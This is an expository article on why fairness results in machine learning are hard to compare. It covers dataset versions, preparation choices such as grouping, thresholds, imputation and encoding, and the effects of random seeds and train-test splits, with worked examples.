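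One dataset can also have several DOIs. UCI's German Credit has two further DOIs, one listing Stamate, Magoulas and Thomas as authors (*Statlog (German Credit Data)*, 2024) and the other listing Sokol and Flach (*German Credit Data Set*, 2024). Both groups had used the data in their papers, but Hans Hofmann supplied it. A reader who compared only the DOIs would think these were three different datasets.

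A reliable dataset reference combines several identifiers. For Bank Marketing, it could give UCI's DOI, the file name `bank-full.csv`, the download date, the 45,211 rows and 17 columns, and the file's SHA-256 checksum. A row count taken after preparation would also help another team tell whether a discrepancy came from the file or from a later step.

Checking that copies of a dataset match exactly cannot reveal an error they all share. ProPublica linked COMPAS scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. Criminal Justice Datasheets points out that the data include only charges in Broward County, so a person who reoffends elsewhere does not count as a reoffender.

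### Why corrections break comparisons

When someone corrects a dataset, the old file usually stays in circulation, so the correction adds another variant. The corrected dataset may also have several versions. For example, UCI published South German Credit in 2019, but the R documentation page *South German Credit Data* cites a separate UCI entry from 2020, which is labelled an update and has a different DOI.

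Copies can also mix the old and new versions. Two R packages contain a dataset called `german`, and the documentation for both cites Grömping. In the package rchallenge, R Documentation's *german* describes data with Grömping's corrections. In gamclass, R Documentation's *german* repeats UCI's description of the corrected dataset, but the dataset's columns still have the old codes, including A91 to A94 for personal status and sex. A citation of Grömping's report therefore doesn't prove that a researcher used the corrected data.

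Results from before and after a correction are not directly comparable. A trivial classifier that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right for 54.9% of the people in ProPublica's two-year COMPAS file and 63.8% of those in Barenstein's corrected file. That difference of nearly nine percentage points is larger than the improvement many new methods could offer. A researcher who compared a new method's accuracy on the corrected file with an older paper's published accuracy could mistake the difference for progress.

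A researcher can deal with this by running both the new and older methods on the corrected file. If the older method's code is unavailable, running the new method on both files at least shows how much of the difference comes from the data. The old file has to remain available, clearly marked as superseded, so that others can check the results that depend on it.

The corrected German Credit data does not support a valid comparison of men and women, so researchers cannot correct the published results for sex. They can rerun those experiments with age as the protected attribute instead.

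## How preparation steps change fairness results

Two teams can start from the same file, with matching checksums, and still report different fairness gaps because they prepared the data differently. Comparing accuracy often won't reveal this. Some preparation choices affect only how researchers group people when they compute the metric, so the predictions and the accuracy stay the same. Others change the predictions for a few members of a small group, which barely affects accuracy but can shift that group's true-positive rate, as in the earlier income example.

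In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) measured how individual preparation steps affect fairness. They collected 37 pipelines, each a series of preparation steps followed by a classifier, mostly from Kaggle. To test a step, they trained the pipeline with and without it on the same 70% of the rows, then compared the two sets of predictions for the remaining 30%. They tested 69 steps and ran each comparison ten times. Steps that substantially changed the distribution of the data, or altered the records of minorities, tended to make the predictions less fair.

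### Selecting rows

Researchers who use ACSIncome must choose whose records to include. Ding, Hardt and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Retiring Adult* (2021) to replace Adult, drawing on a survey that covers every US state. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) uses the national table for 2018, with 1,664,500 people. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses 195,665 Californians from the same year, and *Where to Intervene?* uses 16,337 people from Utah. Results from the three papers are hard to compare because Ding and colleagues found that fairness metrics and the effects of interventions vary greatly between states. When they trained a classifier in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could improve or worsen.

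Filters matter within a single state too. By default, ACSIncome includes only people over 16 who usually worked at least one hour a week and had an income of at least $100. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) compares this with a version that keeps people who did not work or who reported losses. In California, 43.8% of women had incomes above $36,000 under the default filters, compared with 29.4% under the broader ones. An accurate classifier's predictions roughly follow the true shares, so a change this large can easily affect the demographic parity difference.

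A filter can also remove one group more often than another. ProPublica's preparation of COMPAS excludes defendants whose screening and arrest were more than 30 days apart. Biswas and Rajan note that the preparation removes men more often than women. This imbalance does not necessarily distort the result. They found no bias from five of the six steps in the COMPAS pipeline they tested.

### Merging and dropping small groups

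COMPAS sorts defendants into six racial categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. The audit by Simson and colleagues included 69 papers that used the dataset, and 59 of them gave enough information to reconstruct how the researchers had handled race. Those 59 papers took eight different approaches:

| Treatment of race | Papers |
|---|---|
| Dropped some groups | 38 |
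| Kept everyone but merged groups | 20 |
| Used all the data unchanged | 1 |

The most common choice was to keep only African-American and Caucasian defendants. Of the 59 papers, 53 were left with just two groups. Only the paper that used all the data kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* also restricts COMPAS to the two largest racial groups, which leaves 5,278 defendants. If its other filters match those of ProPublica's regression sample, which has 6,172 defendants, the restriction excluded 894 of them, or about one in seven.

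As long as the predictions stay the same, dropping or merging groups cannot increase the demographic parity difference or the gap in true-positive rates. Both metrics are the highest group rate minus the lowest. Dropping a group either removes one of these extremes or makes no difference. When two groups are merged, the new rate is a weighted average of the original two, so it lies between them. For example, if a classifier correctly identifies 80% of the 190 actual positives in one group and 40% of the 10 in another, the merged rate is 78%, which hides the smaller group's poor result.

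Papers that use more groups can report larger gaps even if their classifiers are no less fair. *Where to Intervene?* divides ACSIncome into people recorded as "White alone" and everyone else. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* keeps five racial and ethnic groups, the smallest with 3.6% of the people, and reports the largest difference between any two. One of its models has an accuracy of 82.2% and a demographic parity difference of 0.353. Merging the four groups other than White would not change the model's predictions or accuracy, but the gap would be 0.353 or less.

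One argument for leaving out very small groups is statistical. *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) reports that Asian and Native American defendants each make up less than 1% of its COMPAS data. A true-positive rate for so few people is mostly noise, and a metric based on the largest gap between groups will often reflect whichever small group had an extreme result by chance. Simson and colleagues accept that results for small groups can be unstable, but recommend measures that report the uncertainty instead of removing the people. They suspect that researchers also leave groups out for convenience, because methods are easier to develop and compare with only two groups.

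### Turning age into two groups

Splitting age into two groups is a form of merging, and the position of the boundary can decide which model looks fairer. Take 1,000 people with a positive outcome and two models with these invented true-positive rates:

| | Under 25 | 25 to 59 | 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a positive outcome | 100 | 700 | 200 |
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Model 2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

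If the researcher splits the data at 25, model 1 finds 490 + 180 = 670 of the 900 older people, for a rate of 0.744 and a gap of 0.744 − 0.50 = 0.244. Model 2 finds 680 of the 900, for a rate of 0.756 and a gap of 0.106.

Another researcher might compare people aged 25 to 59 with everyone else. Model 1 finds 50 + 180 = 230 of the 300 people in the combined younger and older group, a rate of 0.767, which is 0.067 above its rate for the middle group. Model 2 finds 185 of the 300, or 0.617, which is 0.183 below its rate for the middle group. Now model 1 looks fairer:

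| Grouping | Gap for model 1 | Gap for model 2 | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 against 25 or over | 0.244 | 0.106 | Model 2 |
| 25 to 59 against the rest | 0.067 | 0.183 | Model 1 |
| Under 60 against 60 or over | 0.225 | 0.181 | Model 2 |
| All three groups | 0.400 | 0.200 | Model 2 |

Each model's predictions are the same in every row of this table, so its accuracy is too. The order reverses because model 1 does badly for the youngest people and well for the oldest, and combining the two groups largely cancels out these differences. Model 2 does worse for both groups than for people aged 25 to 59, so combining them hides less.

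Researchers use different boundaries on the same dataset. Simson and colleagues found that papers using Bank Marketing split age in three ways, and even those that singled out a middle group differed in which side of the boundary they put people aged exactly 60. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) splits at the dataset's mean age, so the boundary depends on which rows the researchers select.

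The boundary also affects interventions that try to equalise treatment on either side of it. *Fair Forests* (2017) tested this on German Credit and a health dataset, using decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes/no questions. One type of tree was trained to reduce discrimination at a single age boundary, while another kept age as a number and was trained to reduce it at every boundary. The numeric-age trees were fairer across all possible boundaries than the others were at the one boundary they were trained for.

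Researchers sometimes also bin age before using it as a feature. In one Adult pipeline, Biswas and Rajan found that binning age and merging education levels into broad categories made the predictions less fair, although custom features in two other Adult pipelines had no such effect. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) proposes choosing the boundaries so that every bin has the same or nearly the same mix of groups. This is already a kind of fairness intervention, so the baseline in a comparison should use ordinary bins.

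### Choosing an income threshold

The Adult dataset records only whether each person earned more than $50,000, so researchers cannot use it to test another threshold. Ding and colleagues traced the original census records and built a closely matching dataset of 49,531 people with their actual incomes. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

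These percentiles help explain why a standard logistic regression on Adult is more accurate for Black people (91.4%) and women (92.7%) than for people overall (85%). In many other applications, models do worse for historically disadvantaged groups. On Adult, a classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would already be right for about 88% of Black people and 89% of women.

Ding and colleagues then varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained a new model each time, using gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that combines many small trees. The demographic parity difference and the gap in true-positive rates both changed substantially with the threshold. Accuracy did too, unlike in the age example, because each threshold creates a different prediction problem.

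The threshold also affected how well interventions appeared to work. Ding and colleagues tested one pre-processing, one in-processing and one post-processing method. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. For the in-processing method, the gap in true-positive rates grew steadily as the threshold changed, even though the method enforced demographic parity. At high thresholds, so few people had a positive outcome that the confidence intervals for this gap became too wide to compare the methods usefully.

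Later papers use different thresholds. *FETA* (2022) uses $30,000 on the reconstructed data because the results of Ding and colleagues suggested that unfairness was most severe around there. This makes the test demanding, but it also leaves an intervention more unfairness to remove than it would have at $50,000. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), a study of how anonymising data affects fairness, uses the median by default and also tests other thresholds. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* still uses $50,000, which 41.1% of the people in its Californian data exceed, so the threshold is far less extreme there than it was in 1994.

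### Handling missing values

Dropping incomplete rows may remove more people from one group than from another, and the people who remain may have different outcomes from those in the full dataset. Biswas and Rajan examined pipelines for a dataset of Titanic passengers in which 20.2% of the rows had a missing value. Two pipelines dropped these rows, which made the predictions less fair. Two others filled in the missing values and produced fairer predictions, but the pipelines also differed in other ways.

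*Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) likewise favours filling in missing values (imputation), because it gave a wider choice of trade-offs between performance and fairness. The paper adds that no single imputation method is likely to work well for every classifier, intervention and metric. Yet in 2026 *Where to Intervene?* dropped every incomplete row from Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome.

Caton, Malisetty and Haas (2022), in *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning*, tested how methods for filling in missing values affect fairness. They deleted 1%, 5% or 10% of the values in randomly chosen columns of the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets, then filled the gaps with nine methods. Some used a simple value such as the column's mean, while others estimated the value from similar rows. They trained three types of classifier on the filled-in data and repeated each scenario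 100 times, which produced 208,800 sets of scores.

The imputation method had a statistically significant effect on every fairness and performance metric, and the effect depended on the classifier. The share of missing values had no significant effect on most metrics. But with so many results, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so significance is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

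The paper's fairness rankings give a better idea. Caton and colleagues ranked 33 combinations of data treatment and classifier, with lower numbers meaning fairer results. For the eight methods that filled in numeric columns, the average ranks were:

| Classifier | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector classifier | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| Logistic regression | 11.0 | 15.3 |
| Random forest | 15.9 | 18.8 |

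The ranges do not overlap, so the classifier mattered more than the imputation method. The fairest of the eight methods also varied by classifier. The method called "stochastic" came first with a random forest, fourth with the support vector classifier and sixth with logistic regression. A researcher therefore has to consider the classifier when choosing the fairest imputation method.

Caton and colleagues conclude that imputation made the models less fair than they were with complete data. Their plots are more mixed, because several methods brought the average odds difference closer to zero. The researchers deleted values completely at random, so the experiment could not capture real data in which one group leaves more questions unanswered. They did not test dropping rows with missing values, and one of their comparisons uses the unreliable labels for sex in German Credit.

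Imputation can discard useful information when the absence of a value helps predict the outcome. People with unstable jobs might leave an employment question blank, and filling in an answer makes them look like people who answered. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023) proves that, in such cases, imputing before classifying can substantially reduce the best accuracy achievable under a fairness constraint. The loss grows as the link between missingness and the outcome gets stronger, and no choice of classifier, imputation method or amount of training data removes it. Researchers can keep the information by adding a yes/no column that records which values were missing.

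### Encoding categories as numbers

One-hot encoding turns a column such as race into numbers by creating a yes/no column for each category. Target encoding instead replaces each category with the share of its members in the training data who have a positive outcome. If one of three Caucasian defendants has a positive outcome, every Caucasian defendant gets the value 1/3.

Target encoding is unreliable for small groups. A category with one member gets a value of 0 or 1, which simply repeats that person's outcome. Smoothing reduces the problem by pulling the value for a small group towards the overall average:

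$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{n_i}{n_i+m}\,\hat{p}_i + \frac{m}{n_i+m}\,\hat{p}$$

Here $n_i$ is the size of the group, $\hat{p}_i$ is its share of positive outcomes, $\hat{p}$ is the share in the whole training set, and $m$ sets the strength of the smoothing. If three of a group's four members have a positive outcome, compared with 40% of the training set, then with $m = 16$ the encoded value is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.47 instead of 0.75. Another option is to add random noise to the encoded values during training so that the classifier relies on them less.

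Mougan and colleagues tested these options on COMPAS with logistic regression, a neural network and gradient-boosted trees. They trained the models to predict whether the COMPAS tool had rated a defendant medium or high risk, so their results are not directly comparable with those from papers that predict reoffending. As a baseline, they trained models without the ethnicity column.

Including ethnicity improved predictive performance in all six comparisons that used noise but made the models less fair, in some cases by a factor of about ten. One-hot encoding and plain target encoding gave similar results. With logistic regression, a moderate amount of noise removed most of the added unfairness and reduced performance only slightly. Adding more noise lowered performance without further improving fairness. Smoothing helped with logistic regression and the neural network but had almost no effect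 on the gradient-boosted trees. The results on Folktables data were very similar.

The researchers also combined ethnicity and marital status into one column with 46 categories. Even when the model did not use the protected attributes, the largest gap in true-positive rates was 0.16 for the combined groups, compared with 0.015 for ethnicity and 0.08 for marital status. Mougan and colleagues connect this with research on people who face discrimination on several grounds at once. Some of the increase is probably a statistical artifact, though, because smaller groups have noisier rates and having more groups makes an extreme rate more likely.

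Biswas and Rajan found that using label encoding instead of one-hot encoding shifted predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group in one German Credit pipeline. Label encoding gives each category an arbitrary whole number, which can affect some models because it imposes an order on categories that have none.

Recent work confirms that different encodings often perform similarly, but their effect on fairness is less certain. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), which predicts diabetes and prediabetes from US health data, found only marginal differences in performance between label, one-hot and target encoding, but did not compare their fairness. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) examined six plausible encodings of race and found that the choice can change which features appear to drive a prediction. The results of an audit that uses such explanations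 to look for discrimination could therefore depend on the encoding, even if the fairness metric does not.

### Selecting features

Datasets often have several columns with overlapping information, so researchers can remove one without losing much accuracy. Fairness may still change, because the remaining columns can have a different relationship with the protected attribute. Removing the protected attribute doesn't fully hide it. Adult's relationship column, for example, has the values "Husband" and "Wife", which reveal many people's sex. Recent papers also differ in which columns they keep. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* uses nine features from ACSIncome and leaves out race, while *Where to Intervene?* keeps race among its ten columns.

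Biswas and Rajan give an example of automatic feature selection with the German Credit dataset. The pipeline kept the six features most strongly associated with the outcome and added two new ones that summarised all the original features. Women received a good credit prediction 11.7 percentage points less often than men without these two steps, and 0.5 points more often with them.

Biswas and Rajan attribute the change to the selection step, which changed the prediction from good to bad for 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women. That difference accounts for only 2.5 of the 12.2 points, so the rest may come from how the two steps work together. The labels for men and women are also wrong in this dataset. The experiment is still evidence that feature selection can change a metric, but not that it made lending fairer to women.

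### What happened with Bank Marketing

Researchers make all these choices together, and Simson and colleagues tested some real combinations in a case study of Bank Marketing. For nine papers, they recorded which file the researchers used, which attribute they treated as protected (age, job or marital status), and how they processed that attribute. They found seven different combinations across the nine papers.

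For each combination, Simson and colleagues trained the same 13 models, 12 from an automated machine-learning package plus a logistic regression, and averaged the scores over ten train-test splits. They measured performance with the F1 score, which balances the share of actual positives a model finds against the share of its positive predictions that are right. They measured fairness with the "equalized odds difference", although the formula printed in the audit compares only true-positive rates. They ranked the models on each measure and checked whether the order was similar across combinations.

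To compare the orders, they used Spearman's rank correlation. If no models are tied, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. Suppose that four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 under one preparation and 2, 1, 4, 3 under another. Each rank changes by one, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(4 × 15) = 0.6.

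Across the combinations, the mean correlation was 0.747 for the F1 score and 0.04 for the fairness metric. A researcher choosing on performance would have picked similar models under any combination, but the fairness ranking under one combination barely predicted, on average, the ranking under another. In one run, the second-fairest model under one combination was the second-least fair under another. Researchers who call one model the fairest "on Bank Marketing" therefore need to say exactly how they prepared the data.

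The near-zero average correlation could result from small changes in fairness scores, because ranks ignore the size of differences and small changes can reorder models with similar scores. Within a combination, the fairest and least fair models were 0.10 apart on average, while the best and worst F1 scores were 0.20 apart, which may have made the F1 ranking easier to preserve. The correlations also varied between pairs of combinations, and some were negative. With only 13 models, two unrelated rankings will often have a correlation of 0.3 or −0.3 by chance.

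Arbitrary preparation does not explain the whole result. Some combinations protect age and others protect job or marital status, so those papers were asking different questions. There is no particular reason to expect the model that treats age groups most equally to do the same for married and single people. Chance probably contributed too, because only about one customer in nine subscribed, so the true-positive rates are calculated from a small part of the test set. Simson and colleagues found that rankings by demographic parity were more stable, and suggest this is because the metric uses every row in the test set.

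Simson and colleagues also tested the mostly fairness-aware methods from an earlier comparison by Friedler and colleagues, and the rankings changed across combinations, as they had for ordinary classifiers. The case study probably understates how much published experiments differ, because it always used every non-protected column as a feature and did not reproduce the papers' other preparation choices.

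## Train-test splits, random seeds and what fixing them achieves

Two teams can prepare the same file in the same way, apply the same method, and still report different fairness gaps by chance. The train-test split is random, and many learning algorithms also make random choices during training, such as the order in which they process the rows. Fixing the seed makes the split and these choices repeatable, but they are still arbitrary because no seed is more correct than another.

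### How far chance can move a fairness gap

A test set is only a sample, so a classifier's true-positive rate on it will differ from its rate across a much larger population. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a gap between two groups, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{V_1 + V_2}, \qquad V_i = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}$$

where $V_i$ is the variance of the measured rate for group $i$, $p_i$ is the group's true-positive rate and $n_i$ is the number of its truly positive people in the test set. Suppose that one group has 40 such people, the other has 170, and the classifier finds about 80% of them in both. The standard error is √(0.16/40 + 0.16/170), or about 0.07. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so one split measures the gap to within roughly ±0.14. A researcher who finds a gap of 0.10 can't rule out a true gap of zero or one of 0.24.

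The smaller group accounts for about four-fifths of the variance. Even with unlimited people in the larger group, the standard error would fall only to 0.063.

Noise also makes classifiers look less fair on average, because the usual metrics count a chance difference in either direction as unfairness. In this example, a classifier with identical true rates in both groups would show an average gap of nearly 0.06. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites evidence that researchers who ignore estimation error also overlook small but real gaps in large groups.

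### Comparing two methods on the same people

A researcher who only wants to know whether a method narrows the gap may need less data. If both classifiers are tested on the same people, anyone they classify identically does not affect the comparison.

If the baseline and the new method disagree on 10% of the truly positive people in each group, and neither is right more often, the standard error of the change in the gap is √(0.10/40 + 0.10/170), or about 0.056. With separate test sets of the same size, it would be about 0.099, and each set would need to be roughly three times as large to match the precision of the shared one. The advantage of a shared test set shrinks as the classifiers disagree more, and in this example it disappears at 32% disagreement, the rate expected when two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Researchers lose this advantage when they compare a new result with a published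 number from a different split.

A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty without this formula. The researcher draws people at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the test set, then calculates both classifiers' gaps on that sample and records the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval.

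This interval treats the two trained classifiers as fixed, so it doesn't cover the effect of retraining them. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) therefore repeats the paired bootstrap for five training seeds, each time with 10,000 resamples of the same 1,000 test documents. It finds no change in the demographic parity difference that is consistent across the seeds.

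### What repeated splits show

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) measured how much results depend on the split. They used Adult, German Credit, two COMPAS files and Ricci, which covers 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam. They split each dataset randomly ten times, with two-thirds of the rows for training and the rest for testing, and ran every method on the same ten splits.

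Friedler and colleagues found that fairness scores varied surprisingly widely across random train-test splits, even for a single method. On the Adult dataset, one in-processing method seemed to offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness between men and women, but its fairness score varied so much that they considered it less desirable. They concluded that one split is not enough and recommended reporting both performance and stability over a moderate number of random splits.

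Friedler and colleagues also compared two ways of encoding the protected attribute, one with all its categories and one with only two groups. For the pre-processing method they examined, the encoding affected accuracy when the classifier was a support vector machine but had less effect on fairness. The fairness scores still varied between train-test splits.

Each new split changes both the training and test rows, so this variation combines measurement error with real differences between the trained models. Measurement error alone must be large for Ricci, where a third of the data is only 39 people.

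Recent papers differ in how many splits and runs they use. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) runs each method 20 times with random 70/30 splits and averages the results. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025), which introduces a method for generating fairer synthetic tables, uses three splits with one run on each, because its results varied much more between splits than between repeated runs on the same split.

Averaging results over several train-test splits reduces the variation caused by the choice of split, but not that caused by which people are in the dataset. Ten splits of German Credit, for example, all draw on the same 1,000 borrowers.

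### Randomness in training

A neural network starts with random weights and processes the training rows in small batches. It goes through all the rows many times, usually in a new random order on each pass, or epoch. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether the starting weights or the order of the rows affects fairness more.

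In one experiment, small networks were trained on ACSIncome with the same train-test split throughout. One set of 50 runs varied both the initial weights and the order of the training data, another varied only the weights, and a third varied only the order. Fairness between men and women was measured as the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

Varying only the row order produced as wide a range of fairness scores as varying both the order and the initial weights, while varying only the weights produced a much narrower range. Ganesh and colleagues also tracked each run's fairness score from epoch 100 to epoch 300, after accuracy had settled. The scores of runs with the same row order but different initial weights had an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs with the same weights but different orders. The pattern was similar for a second census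 task and a dataset of celebrity photographs.

The most recent training batches strongly influence a network, and its predictions are least certain for small groups. High-income women were the rarest combination of sex and outcome in the data, and the share of them whose prediction changed at least once during the later epochs was almost twice that of any other combination. Overall performance varied much less than fairness did.

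Because the order of the training data changes every epoch, a single run includes many orders. Ganesh and colleagues found that the fairness scores from successive epochs of one run had almost the same distribution as the final scores from many separate runs. Researchers can therefore estimate the variation from training with one run instead of many, although this doesn't capture the variation from the train-test split. It also makes it easy to select a flattering fairness score, since stopping a few epochs earlier can change the score with little effect on performance.

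A fixed seed does not always make training repeatable. Qian, Pham and colleagues tested 22 fairness interventions and five baselines on image data in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021). They trained each 16 times with the same seed, split, row order and starting weights. For one intervention, the demographic parity difference ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%.

The variation came from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Software that runs calculations in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and training can amplify the resulting differences.

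Qian and colleagues made 154 comparisons between an intervention and its baseline. In 14 of them, the intervention was less fair on average, but a researcher who ran each only once could have concluded that it was fairer. They also found that only 34% of 32 papers on fairness in deep learning used multiple training runs.

These figures come from image classifiers, and training can be far more stable on tabular data. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran an intervention based on logistic regression with 20 seeds. The group-level results for gender and residency did not change. For age, the intervention altered 86 predictions in 19 runs and 87 in the other. Logistic regression normally has one best solution, so different seeds lead to nearly the same model. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found that the training seed mattered less than the choice of method on every dataset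 except Communities and Crime, which had only 400 test rows.

Differences in arithmetic also matter less once a model has been trained. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept models and data fixed and changed how the hardware multiplied and added numbers. One such change flipped 41 of a language model's 204,204 decisions about tabular records on one graphics processor and 39 on another. No change of this kind altered a pass-or-fail verdict in the main tests they had specified in advance. In an additional analysis with survey weights, one gap moved from 0.04999 to 0.0501, just past the limit of 0.05. Some lower-precision configurations did change verdicts, but only where sampling error already left the verdict in doubt.

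For models that do vary between runs, the number of seeds needed depends on the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$, and the smallest difference worth detecting, $d$. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives figures for speech models that match this formula. To detect a difference of 0.5, one gender metric needs three seeds ($\sigma$ = 0.193), while an accent metric needs 94 ($\sigma$ = 1.219). The estimates of $\sigma$ come from only six runs, so the paper treats these numbers as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

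### When retrained models disagree about a person

A fairness gap can stay the same while individual decisions change, because a new error about one person can offset a corrected error about another. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied this using self-consistency, the probability that two models trained the same way on different samples agree about a person.

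They first set aside 20–30% of the rows for testing. From the rest, they drew 101 training sets at random with replacement, trained a model on each, and had all 101 models classify the same test people. If $B_0$ of the $B$ models give a person a negative prediction and $B_1$ give a positive one, the estimated self-consistency is

$$\widehat{SC} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

The result is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. If 81 models make one prediction and 20 make the other, it is 1 − 3,240/10,100, or about 0.68.

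Cooper and colleagues repeated the procedure on ten splits for most datasets. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and the models were almost evenly divided on nearly a quarter of the people. Most people in Adult scored above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

Cooper and colleagues then took a majority vote of the 101 models and classified a person only if self-consistency was at least 0.75, which required at least 87 models to agree. They concluded that most benchmarks are close to fair once researchers account for this variation, even without a fairness intervention, and named Adult as one of two exceptions. If they are right, many published methods may have been tested on unfairness that came largely from relying on a few models.

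Their tables support this conclusion for some datasets but not for COMPAS. The paper uses the usual definitions, in which the false-positive rate is a share of the truly negative people and the false-negative rate is a share of the truly positive people. In the tables, however, the two rates add up to each group's overall error rate, apart from rounding, so both appear to be shares of the whole group.

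Readers can recalculate the usual rates from the other columns. With logistic regression on COMPAS, for example, 45.3% of non-white defendants received a positive prediction and 14.7% were false positives, so 30.6% were true positives. Another 18.3% were false negatives, so 48.9% were actually positive. The false-negative rate is therefore 18.3/48.9, or 37%. The same calculation gives 53% for white defendants.

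These are the gaps for individual logistic regression models, in percentage points:

| Dataset and protected attribute | False-positive gap, printed | False-positive gap, recalculated | False-negative gap, printed | False-negative gap, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 2.1 | 8 | 2.4 | 16 |
| Adult, sex | 4.7 | 8 | 6.7 | 10 |
| ACSIncome (California), sex | 4.0 | 3 | 4.9 | 4 |
| Taiwan Credit, sex | 0.7 | 1 | 2.4 | less than 1 |

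Taiwan Credit, a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, still looks close to fair, and the gaps on ACSIncome remain small. COMPAS does not look fair, even with voting. After the models declined to classify more than a fifth of the defendants, the recalculated false-negative gap among the rest was 21 points. The demographic parity difference, which needs no recalculation, rose from 14.5 to 18.7 points. On Adult, the false-negative gap also changes direction, because the models miss a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

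None of this affects the finding that individual predictions can be unstable, since self-consistency does not use the true outcomes. But it weakens the case for voting as a substitute for fairness interventions. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) gives another reason for caution, since combining neural networks often benefited the group that was already better off across the 15 tasks it studied.

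In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) extended self-consistency from models trained on resampled data to models with different coefficients but similar accuracy. They searched for such models using records of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons, and found that the models agreed about individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case. The existence of many similarly accurate models therefore doesn't necessarily make decisions arbitrary, although this experiment did not test how much the decisions would change with different training data.

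### Ways to fix a split

The simplest way to fix a split is to publish its seed, but a seed determines which row positions are selected, not which people. Suppose the seed puts rows 2, 5 and 9 of a ten-row table in the test set. If a second team sorts the table differently, those rows will contain different people. If the team instead removes the first row before splitting, everyone else moves up one row, and the same seed may select different positions because the table now has nine rows.

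A software update can also change the split that a seed produces. Version 3.6.0 of R changed how its standard sampling function uses random numbers, so a script with the same seed could select different rows before and after the update.

These failures are easy to miss because the software still produces a valid split. When 30% of the rows are held back, two test sets drawn independently share on average only 30% of their members, or about 90 of 300 people for German Credit. The second team therefore can't compare results on the same people, and may blame the method for a difference that came from the split.

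Publishing a list of the test rows avoids these problems if the row numbers refer to the raw file. The authors also need to identify that file, preferably with a checksum, and state whether the numbering starts at 0, as in Python, or at 1, as in R. If the file has a unique identifier for each person, a list of identifiers is safer because it still works after someone reorders the rows. Teams that filter the data differently can use the same list and ignore the people they removed.

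Some datasets come with an official test file, which fixes the split without a seed or a list of test rows, provided researchers use it. Adult has one, but Friedler and colleagues ignored it and split the training file into new training and test sets.

Researchers can also split by date, as Singh and Castillo did when they tested their models on everyone released in 2019. A date split resembles real use, in which a model learns from past cases and predicts later ones, but it provides only one test set. If a dataset has several rows per person, all of that person's rows should go on the same side of the split. Zhang and Chu split their hospital data by patient for this reason.

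Researchers should split the data before fitting any preprocessing step, because otherwise information from the test rows can leak into training. They should also use separate seeds for the split and for training, so that others can change one without the other. *FairSplit* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over five seeds, but each seed changes the split, the starting weights and the batch order together, so readers cannot tell which contributes most to the standard deviation.

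### Stratifying by outcome and group

A stratified split divides each combination of outcome and group separately. With the Adult dataset, a researcher might put 30% of high-income women, 30% of low-income women, and the same shares of men in the test set.

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 people includes 133 truly positive members of a small group. A random 30% test set will contain 40 of them on average, but could easily contain anywhere from 30 to 50. With 30, the standard error in the earlier example rises from 0.070 to 0.079. A stratified split guarantees 40, which is a modest improvement, but it doesn't control which 40 are chosen.

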